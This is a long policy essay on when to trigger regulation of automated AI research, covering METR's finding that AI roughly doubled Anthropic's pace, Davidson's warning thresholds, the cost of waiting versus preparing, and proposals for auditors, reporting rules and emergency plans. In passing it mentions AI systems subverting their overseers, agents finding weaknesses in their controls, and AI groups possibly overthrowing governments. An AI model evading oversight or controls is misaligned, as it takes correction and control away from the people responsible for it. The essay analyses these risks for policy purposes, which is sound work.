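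Whether the evidence supports the determination depends on how one reads the definition. If total progress has to double, METR's estimate falls just short, though its wide confidence interval includes a doubling. If AI alone has to double the pace, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, as METR guesses, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. The same figures would not meet Davidson's 18-month rule, which requires 36 months of progress in that period. Twelve months at 1.9 times the old rate and six months at the old rate make about 29 months of progress.

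Rodriguez describes Toby Ord's lower reading of the test scores, which gives a pace of about 1.4 after allowing for a single jump from the larger training run behind Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the scores were only the part left unredacted. His reply is fair, but readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the line.

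The public evidence shows that by October AI had come close to doubling Anthropic's pace, but not that it had done so. A threshold meant to have safeguards ready in time should trigger too early rather than too late, so Anthropic had good reason to count what it expected from its next models. But outsiders cannot check a decision that rests on the company's private forecasts, and a less candid company could use the same freedom to decide that it had not crossed the threshold.

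Anthropic made the decision itself. METR could publish its own view, but it had no power to declare the threshold met or to require anything if it was. The announcement came in a prospectus, which may matter because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in one. That gives the company a reason to be candid that a voluntary safety policy does not.

Very little followed automatically. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the first amendment, adds that the company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control over frontier model development. Anthropic did not currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and create new generations of models without meaningful human oversight. Later in November,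 it was trying out a 14-day wait before new models work on their successors. The threshold does not require such steps, and Amodei presents them as voluntary actions towards the law he wants.

The trigger led to an announcement but no fixed response, and it measured only one of the two dangers. People still direct the research at Anthropic, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as The Indian Express reports. A trigger based on human oversight would probably not have gone off yet.

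### Why a trigger may come late

Most of the evidence is inside the companies. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and a co-founder, wrote in his reply to METR that outside observers and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating, because most research happens within frontier AI companies (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). The problem may get worse. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, a government that monitors only released models would miss the ones that matter most.

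Even a company with all of its own data may be slow to recognise acceleration. UA.News reports that Anthropic told investors it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

Part of the delay arises because measuring pace means comparing a period of progress with an earlier one, which gives an average over that period. Suppose a company's pace starts to rise and doubles every 12 months. It will reach three times the old rate, Davidson's danger threshold, after 19 months. But his main warning sign is three years of progress within 18 months, and the company will not meet that condition until just after month 20. By then its pace will be about 3.2 times the old rate, and it will have been past the danger threshold for about a month.

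Davidson also offers a faster version, one year of progress in six months, for cases where AI is very likely to be the cause. In the same example, this sign appears just before month 15, about four months ahead of the danger threshold. A shorter period gives an earlier warning but raises the risk of a false alarm, because a single unusually good model can make six months look exceptional.

Sudden jumps are worse in a different way, because a lot of progress could happen before the condition is met. If the pace rose to ten times normal overnight, the 18-month condition would take only two months to meet, but those two months would contain 20 months of progress at the old rate. The company would still need time to test its models and analyse the results.

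The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the dispute over automated AI research. Anthropic's doubled pace, for instance, fits both the start of an explosion and a one-off gain from a useful tool. By the time the two predictions differ clearly, it may be too late for a slow response. A trigger should therefore be an event that both sides would agree had happened, such as AI agents starting large training runs without approval, even if they disagree about what will happen next.

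### Indicators, auditors and safety margins

Better indicators could shorten the delay. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper, proposes that companies and independent organisations track the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Its measures include how companies split research spending between computing and staff, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people in charge of them. Some of these could change before a company's models start improving faster. For example, if researchers stopped running experiments and spent their days approving AI proposals, staff records would show it within weeks.

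A company could easily game any single indicator, but it might struggle to game several at once. If it understated the share of research that AI does, for example, it would have more trouble making its computing bills, staff time and code records match the false figure. The indicators would still need interpretation. Higher spending on computing could mean that AI agents were replacing people, or only that chips had become scarce.

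Auditors could do this interpreting, and METR has some experience of it. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes METR had reviewed, so outside review can improve what a company reports about itself.

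In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether a finding depended on what was missing. This lets the public know how much it is taking on trust. A body that decides whether a trigger has occurred would need more than this, including fixed dates for its decisions, a right to see the data without being invited, and an obligation on the company to act on the result. Anthropic's policy already requires external reviewers of its risk reports to be free of major conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, but it does not let them decide whether its threshold has been met.

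If a trigger is bound to be late, setting it lower can compensate. Nuclear arms control has a way of working out how much lower. A country's "breakout time" is how long it would need to produce enough material for one weapon once it decided to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, so that other countries would have time to detect the attempt and respond without having to know whether Iran intended to build a bomb.

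The equivalent for AI is how long a company would need to reach a dangerous capability if it put everything into automated research. The trigger should occur while this time is still longer than the response takes. In the previous section's example, a government that had committed in advance still needed four months to act. If research might run at twice the old pace, those four months could bring eight months of ordinary progress, so the trigger has to come at least that far before the danger. If it might run at ten times the old pace, the margin has to be at least 40 months of ordinary progress. This calculation needs a forecast of the pace, and Davidson suggests that companies estimate how fast they could progress if they went all out on capabilities.

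Breakout time is much easier to calculate for uranium than for AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh stockpiles, and physicists know how much material a bomb requires. Nobody knows how far today's models are from a given danger, and estimates of how fast automated research could become differ enormously. A cautious margin of 40 months might well mean that the trigger should already have gone off. That would be acceptable if the response were to admit auditors or require approval for large training runs, but a halt would sacrifice a great deal. A severe response therefore needs a trigger closer to the danger, which increases the risk of acting too late.

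## The case that a trigger is premature

Nobody can yet calculate how early a trigger has to come, and critics conclude that it is too soon to write one into a law or a company's policy. When they call a trigger premature, they may mean any of three claims:

- The threshold is far off, so nobody needs a rule yet.
- People know too little to write a good rule.
- Automated research is the wrong thing to attach a rule to.

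A critic can hold one of these claims without the others. Dean Ball, for example, thinks AI may soon advance faster than ever before, yet he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. The claims also need different answers. Evidence that automation is near would answer a critic who thinks the threshold is far off, but it would only worry one who thinks the rule would be bad, because the rule would take effect sooner.

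### If the threshold is far off

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a related argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Anthropic wrote of AI that designs and develops its own successor, "We are not there yet".

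Forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI system able to take over AI research in about 2030, and now expects it in 2027. His colleagues also forecast 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half. A forecast that one report can move by three years is too unstable to show whether the danger is imminent or remote.

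That automated AI research may be far off is a weak objection to a conditional rule, because the response never happens if the condition never arises. Keeping the rule ready still costs money, for things such as testing, reporting and officials' time. Suppose this costs 1 unit a year, and the rule would prevent 50 units of harm if a company crossed the threshold. Keeping it ready is then worthwhile in any year when the chance of a crossing is above 2 per cent.

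This reply works only if the trigger measures the right thing. A law that required a halt once AI wrote 80 per cent of a company's code would have stopped Anthropic by June 2026, even though people still directed its research. A trigger can also do harm before it is reached, if companies avoid useful automation to stay below it. So even someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is decades away has a reason to care how well the rule is written.

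### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while evidence comes in. Suppose a legislature can write a rule now or in a year. A rule that uses the right measure would bring 100 units of benefit. One that uses the wrong measure would do 20 units of harm through false alarms and wasted effort. The legislature has a 50 per cent chance of picking the right measure today, and a year of better evidence would raise this to 90 per cent. The expected benefits are:

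- rule written now: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 units
- rule written in a year: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88 units

If nothing else changes during the year, the legislature should wait.

But the legislature might lose the chance to act while it waits, and end up with no rule at all. If the probability of this happening within the year is q, waiting is worth 88 × (1 − q), which falls below 40 only when q is above about 55 per cent. If nobody could change a rule once it was written, the critics would be right to wait even at considerable risk of losing the chance to act.

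However, legislatures can usually change their rules. Suppose a legislature that already has a rule can rewrite it after a year, using the same new evidence, and that the rewriting and the year under a possibly faulty rule together reduce the value by 5 units. It gets 83 units if the chance to act stays open. If the chance closes, it still has the original rule, worth 40 units. The table shows how much difference this makes.

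| Can the legislature revise a rule it writes now? | Writing it now is better if the chance of losing the opportunity is above |
|---|---|
| No | 55% |
| Yes, but it has only an even chance of actually doing so | 40% |
| Yes, and it certainly will | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the case for waiting depends on how easily people can correct a rule and how soon the opportunity might disappear. The value of q depends partly on how near the threshold is, which is disputed. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, Paul Christiano sees a risk that an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and even succeed. Someone who agrees with him could easily put q above 11 per cent, while someone who finds Naam's estimate convincing would probably put it much lower.

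The opportunity could also disappear for political reasons. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A law that could interrupt research becomes harder to pass as more people's savings depend on that research continuing.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with motor cars. A rule based on dust would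 have improved the roads without reducing crashes or exhaust fumes.

Critics of a trigger emphasise how little is known at the start, while advocates emphasise the loss of control later. Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. For lawmakers, this suggests mild responses and rules with expiry dates. The advice also applies to the companies, because their decision to hand research over to AI may be hard to reverse. If a company's staff no longer know how its models are trained, a regulator cannot restore human oversight simply by ordering it.

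Revising a rule is harder in practice than in the example, because people become attached to the first number written down. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that September California used the same number to decide which models its new AI safety law would cover. Between the order and the law, developers learned to make models more capable by letting them reason for longer before answering, which a count of training operations largely misses.

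A threshold for automated research could last just as long. If a law adopted Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace, companies would build their measurements around it, and any legislator who proposed another figure would have to explain why the old one was wrong. An expiry date would force legislators to decide again, but if they were short of time they might simply renew the old number. The possibility of revising a rule therefore doesn't answer the objection about bad numbers. That objection is a reason to leave the exact figure to a technical body that can change it without a new law.

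### Whether slowing research would only delay the problem

Smith doubts that automated research is the right thing to regulate. If an intelligence explosion becomes possible at some level of capability, he argues, AI will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress would move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anyone could bring one about. He also expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even at the current steady rate.

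His argument counts against anyone who presents pacing as a permanent solution. But two to five extra years could be very valuable if people used them to build defences that take years to complete. Smith also doubts that safety research could keep up with a true explosion. That is a reason to keep people in control of whether and how one starts, which a rule about speed alone does not do.

### Weak and strong recursion

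Ball argues more fully against the usual target in *Iron Makes Iron*, published on his blog Hyperdimensional in November 2026, the week after METR's report. He works at OpenAI, which would lose a great deal from a ban on automated research, but he says the post reflects only his own views. He is not repeating an agreed company position, since OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

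Ball distinguishes two ways in which a technology can improve itself:

- Weak recursion occurs when a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for laying more track.
- Strong recursion would occur if a technology could plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own.

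He considers weak recursion the historical norm, and AI has contributed to AI research in this way for years. As far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never happened. Even humans don't do it, since each generation passes more knowledge to its children but does not design better brains for them.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, following goals that managers and executives have set. He therefore regards the report as undeniably good evidence of weak recursion, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in it or in the companies' own figures. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Ball answers that AI agents use inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) to write code, design experiments and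 generate data, and that every frontier company has expanded its inference compute enormously. In his account, the money a company can raise limits how far the recursion can go.

He does not conclude that weak recursion is safe. He thinks it could produce a faster rise in capabilities over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and make the best systems considerably more dangerous in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. He would require the largest companies to do the following:

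- admit outside evaluators into their development teams
- disclose worrying cases of misalignment or loss of control, even if they did no material harm
- maintain rigorous cybersecurity
- be open about their safety practices and submit to audits of whether they follow them.

He also supports laws, regulations and norms worldwide to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". But he opposes treating any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. He compares this to the climate movement, which in his view shifted from cutting carbon emissions to opposing growth and energy use in general. He worries that fear of self-improvement could lead to bans on AI progress in fields such as biomedicine, and to neglect of economic growth and national security.

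The comparison with iron leaves out the feedback loop that makes automated research unusual. Better AI enlarges a company's research workforce, whereas better iron did not produce more smiths. This feedback can begin while people still set the tasks.

The line between weak and strong recursion may also be hard to see from inside a company. If people specified nine tenths of the research tasks one year, half the next and a tenth the year after, strong recursion would approach without an obvious turning point. Few proposals would ban what Ball defends. Scher and colleagues' treaty would prohibit most research on more capable AI, but Amodei's waiting period would only delay the use of each new model in research. Ball's argument is therefore strong against a trigger based on how much research AI does, but much weaker against one based on who directs it.

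### What the "self" refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a more basic objection to the concept by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. He quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". For example, a test score can replace an engineer's judgement about whether a program works. So people replace particular human judgements with automatic signals, and the results are only as good as those signals. The AI system does not improve "itself" as a whole.

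Such signals are good in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains to training on such problems. He does not dismiss these gains, but he argues that progress on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need, such as recognising that a line of research has failed. He cites the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did not adjust when an approach was obviously failing.

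He also expects a closed loop to get worse without new input. Many copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to choose similar tasks and repeat each other's ideas. He compares this to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it breaks up into noise. This failure is possible but not inevitable, since experiments bring in information that the model did not have. Salvaggio accepts that the agents could be given more varied input, but says that doing so is very different from running a swarm of them on tasks that a computer can grade.

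His other concern is commercial. He calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's sale of shares, with the most useful evidence redacted. He says that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the report, though METR takes no payment for its evaluations.

A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, and a warning of dangerous acceleration in a prospectus could deter investors as well as attract them. But his suspicion counts against any trigger that depends on a company's announcement. A company might announce that it had crossed a threshold when it wanted to impress investors, and stay quiet when an announcement would stop its research.

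### A trigger for loss of oversight alone

A narrow trigger could avoid much of what Ball and Salvaggio object to. It would apply only when a company removed people from certain decisions, regardless of how much code AI writes or how fast models improve. Its drafters could draw on Salvaggio's analysis, which suggests listing the human judgements that no automatic signal may replace. The list might include which research to pursue, whether to start a large training run, and whether a new model is safe enough to work on its successor.

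This trigger would work without forecasting the pace of progress or defining an intelligence explosion. A company could still use as much AI as it likes under human direction. Ball already supports laws with this purpose. The claim that automated research is the wrong target is therefore a good objection to broad triggers, but not to all triggers.

The narrow trigger would probably become a real burden soon, however. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI within a short time, and that people would eventually be left reading experimental results and reviewing reports. If that is the plan, a rule that reserves important decisions for people would begin to restrict the companies within a couple of years, so its supporters cannot defend it by saying that the condition may never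 arise. The rule would also not address the dangers of speed if progress became much faster while people stayed in charge.

### The US government's refusal

The United States has the most advanced AI companies, and its president has said that he will not limit them. At the end of September, Donald Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Earlier that month, he said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He presents AI as a contest with China that has no second place. He said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

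His advisers add that worried companies can act on their own. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop without being forced to, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). He also said the government already has adequate tools. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks suspects the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from newer rivals, and says they already have a reason to be careful because they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

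Liability does encourage care where a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. It gives less protection against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Kratsios and Sacks are right that a company can slow down without permission. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. But this did not hold back its competitors. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

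The president's staff also disagree among themselves, though his public position doesn't show it. In May, Sacks persuaded him to scrap an executive order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump later signed a slimmer version at the urging of his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials have since met almost daily to discuss the risks and possible guardrails.

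For now, a federal trigger would depend on an administration that has promised not to slow AI, so companies would have little reason to believe the government would act on it. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and that Representative Lori Trahan's revised federal bill treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

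### Emergency powers and false alarms

The administration's promise did not rule out stopping a model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, welcomed the ban because it proved that the government could act. But in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he also complained that officials had acted from bad motives and "like a clown show". One of his interviewers said that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful.

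The ban shows that a government can misuse its powers without any agreed trigger. A law that stated the evidence required, applied the same threshold to every company and ended each order automatically after a few weeks could leave officials less room to punish a company they disliked. But it would also give them a permanent legal basis for stopping research. Much of the evidence about automation is secret, so courts and the public would struggle to tell abuse from an honest mistake. This objection applies even to a carefully written rule, and it is strongest against a power to order a halt.

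A trigger could also push officials into acting on a false alarm. Ball writes that METR's findings made some prominent people in AI safety feel physically ill. The AI Futures Project said that if its new forecast was right, it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Thezvi, who is very worried too, thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

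Suppose the law had already required a halt once AI doubled a company's pace. Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met its own threshold, which is defined in roughly those terms, so regulators would have had to stop its research. Yet METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3 times. An official who doubted the figure would still have found it hard to let the research continue, because everyone would have known the threshold had been met and the official would have been blamed for any disaster that followed. The people harmed by an unnecessary halt, such as patients whose treatments were delayed, might never have known that it had harmed them.

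Companies and their investors would press just as hard against a halt, but pressure from both sides does not produce good judgement. A mild automatic response, such as an outside review of the evidence and a short delay before companies use new models in the research, would let an official act at once without relying entirely on one estimate. Calls for a halt would probably continue during the review.

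## Why planning can be worthwhile before any threshold is reached

An outside review of a sudden speed-up can start at once only if somebody has already hired the reviewers, given them access to the company's records and agreed on what they will measure. A government can do all this without promising to slow anyone down. To support such preparation, someone only has to believe that the government might need to respond and would respond better if it were ready, whereas committing to a response requires believing that a particular trigger and response are good enough to settle in advance.

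*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but most agreed that it was possible and warranted preparation now. Participants included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed less about how to prepare, and the workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

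### Planning for the day after

The most detailed proposal for preparing without committing is an August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026). Its sixth recommendation is that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write guidelines for managing very rapid growth in AI capabilities. AI companies, chipmakers, foreign developers and outside evaluators would all contribute. The guidelines would cover, among other things:

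- thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI systems do AI research
- how much human oversight the research needs
- how companies should divide resources between improving capabilities and making them safe
- how to move researchers and compute to other work while keeping the companies commercially viable.

Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds, such as an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. They stress that these are illustrations, not proposals, and they do not ask anyone to carry out the guidelines now or commit to a particular set.

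In their view, the guidelines are useful mainly as an exercise in planning for the "day after" explosive growth, and nobody would have to follow them to the letter. Suppose officials and companies rehearse a week in which one company's internal model has improved as much in a month as it did in the previous year. They might discover that no agency has the legal power to see the company's records, or that safety teams have no projects ready for 10,000 extra chips. They could fix both problems in advance, and the work would be useful even if the real event looked quite different.

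However, the guidelines would be closer to a commitment than this description suggests. Their recommended contents include if-then commitments. Under the proposal, crossing a risk threshold would only lead the government to consider moving resources, but officials may find it hard to ignore a number that an official body has published.

### When preparation pays

Let k be the cost of preparing, p the probability that the danger arises, and b how much better things would then go if the government had prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if p × b is greater than k, that is, if p is greater than k/b.

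Suppose preparing costs 2 units and would save 50 if the danger arose. Preparing is then worthwhile if the danger is more than 4 per cent likely. In an earlier example, a halt that cost 40 units and prevented 80 units of harm was worthwhile only above 50 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent should therefore prepare, for an expected gain of 3 units, and reject an immediate halt, which would bring an expected loss of 32. An immediate halt commits the government to the full cost before it knows whether the danger is real, whereas preparing lets it spend a little now and decide about the expensive part later, when it knows more.

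The estimate of b has to allow for the chance that the plan is not used. If the government would ignore its plan half the time, the expected benefit falls to 25 units, and the danger has to be more than 8 per cent likely for planning to be worthwhile.

Preparation can be useful even if the danger never arises. If better security and expert staff are worth 1.5 units for other reasons, the net cost of preparing falls to 0.5 units, and preparing is justified if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. If they are worth more than 2 units, the government should pay for them even if it thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible. The Institute for Progress makes this argument for expert staff in government, who would help manage many risks from AI even if nobody ever fully automated AI research.

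Some preparation also makes a slowdown less likely. The think tank argues that if society can withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption, AI research can go further before pacing becomes necessary. So even people who don't want a slowdown have a reason to support stronger defences.

### What has to start early

Some preparation can wait. Forethought gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon do this far faster, extra effort today has limited value, because AI will later do much more of the same work. Early work matters most when a danger will arrive before AI can help with it, or when the work takes years.

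Auditors need information about the companies early, as a baseline for later comparison. If they arrive after research has sped up, they can't tell how fast it went before unless the company kept suitable records. The US government used emergency powers in January 2024 to collect information from AI developers and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalized it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models that only their own staff use.

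Toner and colleagues warn, however, that strict legal reporting requirements could lead companies to give their lawyers more say over what they share, and could lock in questions that soon go out of date. The Institute for Progress wants legal duties only for matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection, and would keep the publication of scientific data voluntary. That would limit the burden on companies, but it would also let them decide whether to release much of the information about the pace of research.

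The government also needs people who can interpret the reports. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of them inside the companies. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress could raise the budget in a single vote, but the center would need much longer to recruit specialists and win the companies' trust.

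Tools for checking compliance with an international agreement will take even longer to develop, because engineers have to build prototypes and try to defeat them. One rack of advanced AI hardware can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing might cost tens of millions. The Institute for Progress proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use their chips. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated.

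The think tank cites Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear tests, as a precedent. It began in 1959, four years before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban there. Likewise, if verification tools aren't ready, a government that wants a narrow agreement on automated research may get only a crude one, or none.

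Defences against biological attack depend on factories and equipment that take years to build. The Institute for Progress wants the government to keep vaccine and drug factories on standby, stockpile respirators and spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in places such as wastewater. It concedes that AI had not measurably helped novices to make biological weapons as of mid-2025. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be useful even if AI never helps novices to make such weapons.

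There is less time to prepare in cybersecurity. In August the think tank estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to strengthen American systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

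Governments could write emergency plans more quickly, but they would still have to test them. Chan and colleagues recommend separate plans for mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI, along with war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They also suggest agreeing in advance with data centre operators how to pause particular kinds of research.

The United States has begun some of this work. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI's parent agency and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without being told to. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that developers should expect agents to frequently find weaknesses in their controls, and should hold drills and be able to shut agents down quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*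 traces the work to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The agencies took about 15 months to produce a voluntary guide. If progress ran at double its earlier pace, 15 months would bring two and a half years' worth of advances. The guide also covers individual incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so it would give officials no guidance if models began to improve ten times as fast but nothing had gone wrong.

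### Five tests for early measures

The Institute for Progress proposes five criteria for choosing what to do now. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely
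4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

The think tank says all 23 of its recommendations meet these criteria. The table shows how two of them compare with the criteria. One is to strengthen cybersecurity, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in freely available software that critical infrastructure depends on. The other is to tighten export controls on AI chips, including by ending approved sales of powerful American chips to China and stopping smuggling.

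| Criterion | Stronger cybersecurity | Tighter chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous development | Passes, as it restricts no AI development | Doubtful, as the same chips serve hospitals and automated research |
| Spreads existing AI | Passes, as it gives defenders AI tools | Slows the spread in China, but may leave more chips for American users |
| Worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely | Passes, as human hackers exploit the same flaws | Depends on whether one wants to hold back Chinese AI for other reasons |
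| Fair to the cautious | Passes if the government pays, so that no company bears the cost alone | Gives the United States time to be careful, but penalises careful Chinese developers too |
| Hard to misuse | Mostly passes, though sharing data on internet traffic could aid surveillance | Doubtful, as officials decide who gets chips |

Cybersecurity planning is clearly worthwhile before any threshold is reached. The main reservation is about a proposed system in which internet, cloud and financial companies would pool data to track AI-driven attacks. The government could leave out that system and still adopt the other cybersecurity proposals.

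Chip controls are much more open to dispute. The Institute for Progress estimates that American organisations have access to about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that tighter controls could raise that ratio to well over a hundred and add several months to the American lead. That may be a good reason to adopt them, but anyone who doubts that the United States would use the extra months to be careful, or who gives priority to an agreement with China, could regret them. The government has already used export controls to ban Claude Fable, and even a supporter of the ban found the process chaotic. Tighter controls are a strategic choice, and a small chance of an intelligence explosion is not enough to justify them.

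### What an unprepared public might demand

The Institute for Progress also warns that if automated research starts to cause visible harm and the government has no plan, the public will probably demand action, and politicians may choose whatever measure is most readily available, such as a ban on new data centres.

Such bans are already under discussion. According to the think tank, dozens of projects worth billions of dollars were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, and fourteen states are considering moratoriums. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres. Public opinion favours restrictions more generally. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act on AI, estimates that the issue was perhaps the fourth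 or fifth largest driver of the voter backlash in November's elections.

A ban on new data centres would be a poor response to automated research. It would also restrict compute for medical and commercial uses of AI. Companies could continue their research on the chips they already own, so a ban would help only if a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the feedback loop.

It is less clear that planning for automated research would prevent such bans. People often oppose data centres because of electricity prices, noise or the effect on their town. The Institute for Progress seems to recognise this, because it also recommends that developers negotiate payments, jobs and other benefits with host communities. A government plan for an intelligence explosion would not address these concerns. It might matter more after an AI disaster, when legislators want to act within days and look for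 a proposal that is already worked out.

### How contingency plans have worked elsewhere

South Korea's response to Covid-19 shows what preparation can achieve. In 2015 an outbreak of another coronavirus disease, MERS, killed 38 people there, partly because hospitals could not identify cases quickly. The country then changed its rules to let officials approve new diagnostic tests rapidly in an emergency. In December 2019 its health officials held an exercise about a family who returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. Officials already had the legal power, the practice and the contacts with manufacturers when the country's first Covid case appeared on 20 January 2020, and they approved a commercial test about two weeks later.

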